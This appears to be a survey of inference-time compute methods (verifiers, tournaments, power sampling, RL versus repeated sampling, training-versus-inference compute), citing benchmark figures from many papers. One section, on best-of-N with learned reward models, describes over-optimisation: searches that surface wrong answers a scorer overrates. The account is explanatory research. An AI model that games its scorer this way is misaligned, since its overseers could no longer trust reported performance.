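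Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. For several models, the share of accepted programs that worked was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single try, so no amount of resampling could have let them catch up. The errors were ordinary ones. One program converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers, and another failed on an empty list.

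Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models write more fragile code because they understand the tasks less well. They may be right, but the formula predicts the same pattern even if every model's wrong programs pass equally often. A weaker model writes more wrong programs and fewer right ones, so a larger share of its passing programs are wrong.

The limit gets worse when problems differ in difficulty, because the formula then applies to each problem separately. Stroebl and colleagues give rough figures for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% are hard, with a success rate of 13%. A quarter of wrong programs pass the checker.

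| Per 100 tasks | Right program returned | Wrong program returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 56 | 11 | 33 |
| Unlimited attempts | 72 | 28 | 0 |

Unlimited sampling adds 16 right programs and 17 wrong ones. Programs for the easy tasks pass the checker almost immediately, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where only 37% of accepted programs are right. If the model can't solve a task at all, every program the checker accepts for it is wrong.

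It can therefore be better to stop early even if samples are free. With these figures, the third attempt at a task has a 15% chance of returning a right program and a 21% chance of returning a wrong one, so two attempts are best if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good. In the experiments, when the harm from an error was four times the benefit of a success, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four Llama and Code Llama models.

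This is strong evidence about HumanEval's tests, which are known to be thin, but it doesn't show that f has to stay at 25%. Better tests can raise the ceiling, which is the argument for using compute on checking.

### Spending more on checking

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) makes the best early case that a checker can let a weaker model catch up. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each problem and checked each solution up to 50 times, each time rewriting it as a theorem with lemmas and proofs and looking for errors. If the top solutions had nearly equal scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

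On one competition problem, 124 of the 200 solutions answered 1, which was wrong, and only one gave the right answer, 601. A vote would have returned 1. The right solution scored 98% on the checks, while the highest-scoring wrong answer got 76%.

With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored slightly higher than o1-preview's published results on all four benchmarks, though o1-preview had only one try per question. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-preview themselves, it scored 77% on LiveBench Reasoning, one of the four benchmarks, while Gemini with checking scored 69%.

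Their results for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much cheaper model, allow a fairer comparison. In the table, each model checks its own solutions.

| Benchmark | Flash: one try, checked | Pro: one try, checked | Gap, both one try | Gap, both checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 81.4%, 89.0% | 85.2%, 93.4% | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| LiveBench Math | 48.0%, 52.0% | 52.0%, 67.5% | 4.0 | 15.5 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 46.4%, 60.0% | 45.0%, 69.3% | −1.4 | 9.3 |
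| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 13.3%, 33.3% | 6.7%, 53.3% | −6.7 | 20.0 |

Flash with checking matches or beats Pro's single try on every benchmark. When both models check their work, Pro leads on all of them, and by more than it does on single tries, because it is also the better checker. The AIME figures rest on a handful of problems, but the two LiveBench sets have 140 and 200 questions.

### Why models miss their own errors

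Without elaborate prompting, the models of that time were poor checkers. Zhao and colleagues built a test from hard cases left over from their experiments. GPT-4o accepted 77% of the right solutions and 69% of the wrong ones, so its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution was right by only about 1.1. For o1-preview, which accepted every right solution and 31% of the wrong ones, the factor was 3.2.

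A model can miss its own false step because whatever led it to write the step can also make the step look fine on a second reading. Repeating the check doesn't fix that, because averaging removes random mistakes and leaves consistent ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 22.5% of the wrong solutions with one check and only 17.5% with a majority vote of five checks.

Another reason is that an error can be anywhere in a solution. Models often fail to find a mistake in a long solution, but can correct it once someone shows them where it is. Comparing two solutions helps because the point where they disagree is a good place to look for a mistake.

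### Finding errors and confirming them

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a three-step checker called OSVerify based on this difference.

1. Split the solution into halves and quarters, and ask a model for possible errors in each piece, with the whole solution in view.
2. Ask the model 16 times about each proposed error, whether it is imaginary, minor or fatal.
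3. Reject the solution if the share of "fatal" judgments for any one error passes a threshold.

The table gives the share of wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B rejected while rejecting at most 5% of right ones. Voting means 16 independent verdicts on the whole solution.

| Benchmark | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained to judge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
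| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

OSVerify also beat voting at equal token budgets on the research problems, so extra compute doesn't fully explain the gain. But even the trained version is far from replacing an expert, because it passes 38% of wrong research proofs. If one proof in ten is valid, an expert using it would read about 4.6 proofs for each valid one, compared with 7.1 after voting and 10 with no checker.

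The figures also somewhat overstate the checker's performance, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the test. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 valid solutions. In Putnam100, the valid solutions are official ones and the invalid ones come from AI models, so training may partly have taught the checker to recognise a style of writing. On Hard2Verify, where models wrote both kinds, training didn't help. Nie and colleagues instead attribute this to the untrained checker having already confirmed nearly every real error that the first step proposed.

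With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main results still held. Strict checkers can also reject valid proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports a checker that caught all ten invalid proofs in a small test but rejected three of the eleven valid ones. Such checkers tend to flag unstated conventions as errors.

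### Choosing by tournament

A user who only needs the best of several answers can compare them directly, without a verdict on each. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockout tournaments among eight answers. Five judges decided each match, each assessing a different aspect, such as logic or factual accuracy. Every judge compared the pair in both orders, to offset any bias toward the answer shown first or second.

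| Writes the answers | Chooses among them | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | vote | 21.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5-mini | 31.3% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | vote | 53.3% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | vote | 66.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 82.7% | 39.8% |

GPT-5-mini with a tournament nearly matches GPT-5.2 with a vote on AIME and beats it on HMMT (the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament). When both models use tournaments, GPT-5.2 leads by 18 points on AIME, up from 13, and by 4 on HMMT, up from 1. The tournaments use far more compute than the votes.

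In some of these cases, better judging could improve results only slightly. When GPT-5.2 wrote 16 answers to each HMMT problem, none were right for 57% of the problems. The tournament failed to select an available right answer on only 1.1% of the problems.

### When best-of-N finds the scorer's mistakes

A learned reward model scores each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, and best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score. That answer may be good, or it may be a bad one that the reward model greatly overrates. A larger search finds more of these overrated answers, which is a problem called over-optimisation.

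Suppose 10% of answers are right, and one answer in a thousand is wrong but scores higher than any right answer. All other wrong answers score below the right ones. Best-of-10 then returns a right answer 65% of the time, and best-of-50 does so 95% of the time. Best-of-1,000 does so only 37% of the time, because a sample that large usually includes an overrated answer. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, which found that optimizing hard against a learned scorer can make true performance worse.

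Real reward models often make such mistakes. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues found that Qwen-PRM-7B, which scores every step of a solution, accepted 95% of right steps and 69% of wrong ones. They blame the training data. In one widely used set, 73% of the labelled steps are right but only 14% of the full solutions are, because a failed solution usually contains many right steps before the error that ruins it. Training on pairs of right and wrong steps cut the share of wrong steps accepted to 47%, which is still very high.

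A reward model can also choose worse answers than a plain vote, even when there are few to choose from. Guan and Du tested one that led a standard ranking of reward models. With eight answers to choose from, it did worse than the vote in 6 of their 15 comparisons.

### The Nemotron recipe for olympiad gold

The most complete recent test of search with checking is Nvidia's entry in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold threshold, with no proof checker or other tools. The system used three versions of one open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one with extra reinforcement learning on proofs, and one fine-tuned on worked examples of writing and checking proofs.

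For each problem, the system wrote 384 proofs. Each of the two specially trained versions judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments gave it full marks. If none passed, the models revised the best proofs using the criticisms, for up to eight rounds.

Moshkov and colleagues also ran each version alone on 30 practice problems, with 128 proofs per round, which helps separate the effects of training from those of search. The maximum score is 210. The first two columns count only accepted proofs, and the last adds the best remaining proof for each problem without an accepted one.

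| Version that wrote and checked the proofs | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 8, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 34 | 145 | 162 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47 | 152 | 180 |
| Fine-tuned | 70 | 147 | 165 |
| All three together | 91 | 167 | 188 |

Seven more rounds of revising and checking raised the general release's score by 111 points. Extra training raised first-round scores by up to 36 points, but final scores by at most 18. Search therefore raised scores more than extra training did here. Round 1 already includes 128 attempts and their checks, so the table can't show how any version would do with a single attempt.

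Training also improved the checking. On a difficult set of 300 proofs, the general release accepted 32% of the incorrect proofs, the fine-tuned version accepted 4.5%, and the two specially trained versions together accepted 1.1%. The pair also rejected 81% of the correct proofs, but the system could tolerate this because rejected proofs stayed in the pool for revision. By the odds rule, the pair's acceptance multiplied the odds that a proof in this set was correct by about 17, compared with 2.4 for the general release.

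Adding a second model raised the score more than drawing extra samples from the first. Doubling the first-round attempts by the reinforcement-learning version raised the score over all problems from 135 to 139. Using about the same number of extra tokens on the fine-tuned version instead raised it to 159.

Adding more judges didn't catch every error. The three versions gave one accepted proof 24 perfect judgments, even though a simple counterexample refuted its claim. Three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) graded the practice proofs. On the olympiad proofs, their total and the system's own estimate were both about two points above the official total, and the whole excess was on the same two problems.

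### Is a good checker a stronger model in disguise?

Sometimes the checker is clearly the stronger model. Qwen3-8B scored 31% on AIME with GPT-5-mini as the judge, but GPT-5-mini scored 53% by voting over its own answers. Anyone who can afford GPT-5-mini as a judge would therefore do better on AIME by having it solve the problems. On Humanity's Last Exam questions and on choosing chess moves, however, Qwen3-8B with the judge did better than GPT-5-mini with voting. Nemotron's fine-tuned checker also relied partly on another model, because Nvidia used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to build its training examples.

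The Gemini experiments show how much the checker's ability can matter. On LiveBench Reasoning, Flash solved 84 of 140 questions when it checked its own answers. The score stayed at 84 when Pro wrote the answers and Flash checked them, and rose to 97 when Pro did both. On LiveBench Math, using Pro to write the answers and using Pro to check them contributed about equally to the improvement.

A checker can be weaker than the model it checks. GPT-5-mini raised GPT-5.2's AIME score from 66% to 83%, well above the 65% that GPT-5-mini reached on its own with the same method. Liu, a co-author of OSVerify, describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, that passed twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify then found an error in it using GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than GPT-6 Astra. This is one case, picked by people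 who built the tool, but it shows that a good procedure can find an error that stronger models missed.

Lean's core and unit tests check answers without using a language model, but a person or another model must first write the formal statement or the test cases. Pairing a weaker model with a good checker therefore takes the least extra work where these already exist, as in a software project with thorough tests.

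## Can sampling replace training a model to reason?

Models of the same size can differ greatly in how well they reason, depending on their training after pretraining. Experiments seem to disagree on whether sampling can make up for that extra training. With enough tries, base models, which have had only pretraining, solve about as many problems as versions trained with reinforcement learning. Power sampling nearly matches those trained versions while returning a single answer. But Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary chat model, did worse than a reasoning model of the same size even with 256 samples per question.

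These results don't contradict each other. They measure different things, and the trained models in them range from lightly trained to very strong.

### Coverage before and after reinforcement learning

Developers usually train models to reason on problems whose answers a program can check. In GRPO, a standard method, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, often 8 or 16. Each solution scores 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The software subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes solutions with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If every solution is wrong, every result is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

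Reinforcement learning seems mainly to make a model better at finding answers it could already find occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with a few tries, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and usually overtook them. On university science problems from the Minerva paper, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points after 128 tries.

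The table shows one of their own training runs, which started from Qwen2.5-7B. Omni-MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH: 1 try, 256 tries | MATH-500: 1 try, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2%, 69.1% | 34.5%, 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1%, 68.3% | 74.4%, 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1%, 66.6% | 75.4%, 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3%, 63.9% | 76.3%, 95.4% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled single-try accuracy and left coverage almost unchanged. Another 300 steps added little accuracy and lowered coverage on Omni-MATH by about 4 points. At high sample counts, moderately trained models do about as well as base models, so the claim that base models consistently win is a bit too strong. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement-learning algorithms, and all six resulting models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 with 256 tries.

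They also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

Newer base models also rarely find right answers to hard problems, so *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) judges how well such models reason by their coverage over many samples.

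The exception in Yue and colleagues' results was distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's solutions. A 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had higher coverage than its base model at every sample count they plotted. Within that range, drawing more samples from the base model would not have closed the gap, even with an answer key to pick out the correct ones.

### Power sampling

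Most users have no answer key, so coverage alone doesn't help them. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) sought a way to get one good answer from a model that hasn't been trained to reason. If reinforcement learning mostly makes likely solutions likelier, a sampler could do this directly. Their sampler raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With α = 4, the value they mainly used, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

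Lowering the temperature differs from power sampling because it adjusts the probabilities of one token at a time. Suppose an answer can start with token A (40% probability), which leads to one possible answer, or token B (60%), which leads to two answers at 30% each. The most likely whole answer starts with A. A temperature of 1/4 raises the first token's probabilities to the fourth power, so the model picks A only 16% of the time. Power sampling raises the probabilities of the three complete answers to the fourth power, and picks A 61% of the time. It favours a step that leads to one likely solution over a step that leads to many unlikely ones.

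Nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible answer, so Karan and Du used the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which only needs to compare two answers at a time.

1. Write the next 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Decide whether to keep the new version, using the formula below.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then return to step 1 until the answer is finished.

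The chance of keeping the new version is

min(1, [p(new)^α × q(old | new)] / [p(old)^α × q(new | old)])

Here p is the model's probability for the text, and q(new | old) is the chance that step 2 turns the old text into the new one. The q terms correct for step 2 being more likely to produce some texts than others. The sampler sometimes accepts a less likely version, which helps it explore.

The table compares this with ordinary sampling, low temperature and GRPO training on the MATH practice problems.

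| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
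| Qwen2.5-7B | GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA Diamond | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling closes about 87% of the gap between each Qwen model and its trained version, which is impressive for a method that uses no training or verifier. But sampling at a low temperature, which takes no extra compute, already closes 67% of the gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 54% for Qwen2.5-7B.

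The wins over the GRPO models on HumanEval are weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because those models were trained only on mathematics, not programming. This training even lowered Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

These training runs were also small. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 671 tokens per MATH-500 answer, up from 600, so it hadn't learned to write the very long chains of thought typical of reasoning models.

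Long answers are a problem for power sampling because it generates so many extra tokens. With these settings, it generates about 10T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for an answer of T tokens. That is 8.84 times as many at the average length of 679 tokens, but an answer of 10,000 tokens would take about 130 times as many, or 1.3 million. Several later variants aim to make the method more efficient, and the one in *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses the model's uncertainty to guide the resampling.

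### The reasoning floor

In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B up to 256 samples per question and compared it with R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a model of the same size that had received much stronger training, using DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The tests included MATH-500, AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond.

None of the methods used a trained verifier. The simplest was majority voting. For best-of-N, the model rated each of its own answers three times on a scale from −100 to 100. Other methods had the model criticise and revise its answers, or plan several approaches before solving the problem.

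Llama-3.3-70B improved but levelled off below the distilled model. Wang and colleagues call this plateau the "reasoning floor", although it is a ceiling for Llama-3.3-70B. At very small budgets, Llama-3.3-70B was still a reasonable choice for the money. The accuracies appear only in graphs, so the exact size of the gap is unclear.

For the reasoning models, voting beat almost all the elaborate methods. This result also appears only in graphs, and some of the methods that use more compute were run just once, so small differences between them mean little. The elaborate methods sometimes beat voting for Llama-3.3-70B, which presumably had more room to improve by checking and revising its work.

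Another experiment cut off the reasoning models' chains of thought and forced them to answer. The earlier the cut, the closer their scores fell to those of the ordinary models. This suggests that much of the advantage comes from the long chain of thought, though an interrupted model may also do worse than one that reasons briefly from the start.

The paper (titled *Think Deep, Think Fast* in its 2026 conference version) attributes the reasoning models' advantage to reinforcement learning. But R1-Distill-Llama-70B learned by imitating a stronger teacher, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of learning to reason from that of the teacher's data. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that trained verifiers might let ordinary models close more of the gap.

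### Why both sides can be right

Yue and colleagues measured coverage, the chance that at least one of a model's tries is correct. But Llama-3.3-70B had to return a single answer, which also requires selecting the correct one from among the tries. If reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 40%, coverage at 256 tries hardly changes, because it was already over 99%, but the right answer becomes much more likely to win a vote.

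This doesn't explain why power sampling did so well, since it also returns one answer without a verifier. The difference is that Karan and Du compared it with models trained briefly on one set of problems, while Wang and colleagues used a model distilled from one of the best reasoning models of the time. Power sampling would probably struggle to match that model, because it can only favour solutions that are already likely under the untrained model. When the most likely solution is wrong, sharpening the distribution makes that mistake more common.

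A perfect verifier would help the base model compete with a lightly trained model, because their coverage is about equal. It might not be enough to match a distilled model, which can also have higher coverage than the base model.

### How much of the coverage is guessing?

Coverage counts a right answer even if the reasoning behind it is nonsense. Yue and colleagues drew up to 1,024 samples per problem on AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. With that many uniformly random guesses, at least one would be right 64% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but luck could still raise their coverage.

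In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example of high coverage that guessing could explain. One set of probability problems had only 30 different answers, and the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 100% coverage with 8,192 samples. With 30 possible answers, 128 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time.

One proposed measure counts only problems that a model solves on at least a set share of its tries. On five kinds of mathematics problem, the starting model solved 15% of problems at least one time in five and 1% at least four times in five. Training with GRPO raised these figures to 23% and 12%. Reliability matters to anyone without a verifier, but this measure doesn't show whether the starting model could sometimes find a real solution, because a model that solves a problem by sound reasoning once in a hundred tries gets no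 credit at either threshold.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved only if at least one sample had both the right answer and a correct chain of thought. Under this stricter rule, a trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 samples. The two models were much closer on MATH-500 and another competition set, and training brought no improvement on the Minerva problems. These results, too, appear only in graphs.

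The judge was another language model, with 8 billion parameters, and could make mistakes. If it accepted bad reasoning, the base model should have benefited, because it produced more of it. Being too strict with incomplete explanations could have had the opposite effect. Wen and colleagues checked some of the verdicts by hand and tried several rules for combining repeated verdicts.

There is also good evidence that guessing doesn't fully explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved on fewer than 5% of tries, and found at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of them. They did the same for hard AIME problems and found one for five of the six they could judge. They found the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

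Even the hand-checked examples were judged a little generously. In one, the base model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Its method is sound, but the final answer is right only because the two errors cancel when it subtracts the second total from the first.

*INFUSER* (2026) describes a method for training a model on problems it helps to create. Its coverage tests leave out multiple-choice questions because they are even easier to guess. The trained model stayed ahead of the base model through 128 samples on four mathematics sets, but on BBEH, a set of general reasoning tasks, the base model caught up after four samples. Whether training reduces coverage therefore depends on the method and the kind of problem.

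### Can reinforcement learning solve problems the base model never does?

The problems a model newly solves after a short training run are often ones the base model could already solve with repeated sampling. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong with greedy decoding before training but got right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and its single attempts were correct 23.5% of the time.

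Training can also make a model lose solutions it could previously find. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes this to the small groups of samples that GRPO learns from. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer, so the problem usually gives no signal. Training on easier problems changes the same weights and can make the rare solution disappear. Zhou keeps the model close to its original behaviour on problems that the base model failed in all eight attempts. Over three training runs, this gave better single-try accuracy and better coverage than ordinary GRPO.

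A teacher can supply new solutions, which preserving a model's rare ones can't do. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) identified problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 tries. They trained the model on teacher-written solutions to 20 of them, then used reinforcement learning, and repeated the process for three rounds. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, coverage at 256 samples rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. A small amount of outside help made a large difference, so the result isn't evidence that reinforcement learning alone can raise coverage.

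Longer and broader training may help too. According to Wen and colleagues, the 2025 ProRL team suspected that earlier training runs had stuck to one subject and stopped too early. The team found new reasoning patterns after longer training, but also some loss of coverage.

The clearest case of a model learning something new comes from programming puzzles. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on an old factory game, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles, even with 128 tries at each. Ordinary GRPO failed because there were no successes to learn from. Sun and colleagues then gave the model partial credit for each test its programs passed. After this warm-up, they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more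 steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can go far beyond what a practical amount of sampling would find. The result depended on a task where partial progress is easy to score, as it often is for programs but rarely is for mathematical proofs.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found something similar when they limited how much a model could write. They taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one step at a time, then gave it circuits whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the limit. The model rarely solved these even with 1,024 tries. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 with 16 tries each by combining several steps into one. It also used a valid shortcut that training had never required. But before reinforcement learning, the model had solved 39 of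 the 40 circuits whose solutions fit within the limit, so letting it write more might be enough to solve many of the longer ones.

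## How much inference compute replaces how much training compute?

A model with less training can sometimes match a stronger one by using more compute on each answer. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how many questions the model answers, because training happens once but every answer uses inference compute. In most estimates, cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 10 to 30 times as much inference compute per answer. Extra inference stops making up for less training after a few factors of ten, and on hard problems it may not work at all.

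### Matching the budgets

Generating one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text, because the software must also calculate how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much work as running the model. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and generates G tokens over its working life,

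training compute = 6ND

inference compute = 2NG

A model with M times as many parameters, trained on the same text, costs M times as much on both counts. To use the same total, the smaller model can multiply its inference by a factor m, where

6ND + m × 2NG = M × (6ND + 2NG)

Solving for m gives

m = M + 3(M − 1) × D/G

The M comes from the smaller model using 1/M as much compute per token. The rest is the compute saved on training, spread over everything the model ever generates. If the larger model gives one answer per question, m is the number of equally long answers the smaller model can give per question for the same total compute. The table gives m for a larger model with 14 times the parameters.

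| Tokens generated, compared with training tokens | Answers the smaller model can afford |
|---|---|
| One tenth as many | 404 |
| Equal | 53 |
| Ten times as many | 18 |
| A hundred times as many | 14 |

Popular products are near the bottom of this table. In *Trading off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) imagined 300 million people each sending one 1,000-token query a day, or 110 trillion tokens a year. Efficiently training a model the size of GPT-3 takes about 3.5 trillion. At that ratio, the smaller model gets about 15 answers, almost none of them from the compute saved in training.

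The formula assumes the developer puts all the extra training compute into parameters. A developer who also trained on more text would get a larger model that takes less compute to run than one scaled up in parameters alone.

### A model fourteen times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses MATH to compare PaLM 2-S*, a small Google model given extra inference compute, with a model about 14 times larger that answered each question once by greedy decoding.

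The small model used one of two methods. In the first, a version fine-tuned for revision rewrote its answer several times. It turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones, so the final answer had to be chosen from the whole series by a verifier or a vote. In the second, a reward model scored each step of several partial solutions, and a search continued from the best ones.

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty, based on how often the small model solved them, and picked the best settings for each level. Revision alone worked best on easy questions, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing settings this way matched ordinary best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute.

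They assumed that the verifier doubles inference compute, which changes the 3 in the formula to 3/2. They tried three levels of use, in which the model generates 0.08, 0.4 or 11 times as many tokens as it trained on. The compute budget allowed the small model about 258, 63 or 16 answers per question, respectively. The table shows the relative difference between its accuracy with revisions and the large model's accuracy.

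| Questions | Light use (258 answers) | Moderate use (63) | Heavy use (16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | +21.6% | +16.7% | +5.4% |
| Medium | +27.8% | +3.5% | −24.3% |
| Hard | +11.8% | −11.9% | −37.2% |

The small model outperformed the large one at every difficulty level under light use, but only on easy questions under heavy use. Search did worse than revision, and its results ranged from 19.1% better than the large model's to 52.9% worse. None of the search methods made meaningful progress on the hardest fifth of the questions.

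On medium-difficulty questions, the two models performed about equally well when the small one generated 63 answers per question. Including the verifier, this took about nine times the inference compute of one answer from the large model, but the small model took only a fourteenth of the training compute. The small model therefore uses less compute overall when there are few questions to answer.

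However, the comparison favours the small model in several ways. Sorting the questions by difficulty took 2,048 samples per question, eight times the largest budget in the table, and Snell and colleagues didn't count this compute. The sorting also relied on the correct answers, although in separate tests a verifier's estimate of difficulty worked nearly as well at most budgets. Their formula counts verifier compute for the large model, which didn't use a verifier. Without that compute, the small model's budget under heavy use would be about 9 answers instead of 16. Most importantly, the table shows only when a small model can match a large one that uses no inference-time method.

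### Equal inference cost

Someone who downloads a trained model spends compute only on inference, so m equals M. A 7B model can write nearly five answers with the compute a 34B model uses for one.

Wu and colleagues compared Llemma-7B and Llemma-34B at equal inference compute, using a tree search called REBASE. *Inference Scaling vs Reasoning* (2024) explains that a reward model scores partial solutions without completing them first, and the software gives those with higher scores a larger share of the next round of attempts. The 7B model was usually the better choice across the budgets Wu's team tried, and tree search beat ordinary sampling with a seventh of the compute.

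This is better evidence for small models than Snell and colleagues' results, because both models could use the same methods. But the larger model was only five times the size of the smaller one, and both are old and weak by current standards. In Brown and colleagues' equal-compute comparisons, Llama-3-8B did better than the 70B model on mathematics but worse on competitive programming.

The title of a 2025 paper by Runze Liu and colleagues, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, makes a much bolder comparison. Snell and colleagues cite the paper as one of two studies that reproduced their main result with open models. At equal inference compute, a 1B model can generate 405 answers for each one from a 405B model, if no verifier has to check them. A verifier uses about as much compute to score a token as it would to write one, so a 7B verifier would use seven eighths of the compute and leave enough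 for only about 50 answers. A win for such a system would be at least as much evidence of the 7B verifier's ability as of the 1B model's.

In practice, users pay for time and hardware rather than FLOP. *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (Chiarotto, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two Qwen2.5-Coder models matched by running time. The 32B model wrote one completion for each programming task on four Nvidia A100 chips. The 7B model wrote six or seven on a single chip in the same time or less, and returned the one it gave the highest probability.

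The 7B model scored higher than the large model in all ten groups of 150 Python tasks, but the difference on C# was not statistically significant. Seven completions from the 7B model take about one and a half times as much arithmetic as one from the large model, so the smaller model had an advantage in hardware but not in FLOP. The scores measure how closely the output resembles the original programmer's code, and a line that is almost identical to the correct one can still fail.

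Comparisons by running time can also favour the large model. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) tested 13 models that answer questions about images and concluded that small models benefit most from extra inference and can outperform larger ones. The table gives results for two of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-32B, on three of the benchmarks, and the average time per question on the same type of chip.

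| Model and method | WeMath | LogicVista | RealWorldQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct answer | 58.2% | 40.9% | 71.8% | 0.1 s |
| 4B, step by step | 71.6% | 57.6% | 69.8% | 5.9 s |
| 4B, voting | 74.3% | 63.0% | 72.6% | 44.8 s |
| 32B, direct answer | 66.0% | 44.4% | 77.3% | 0.2 s |
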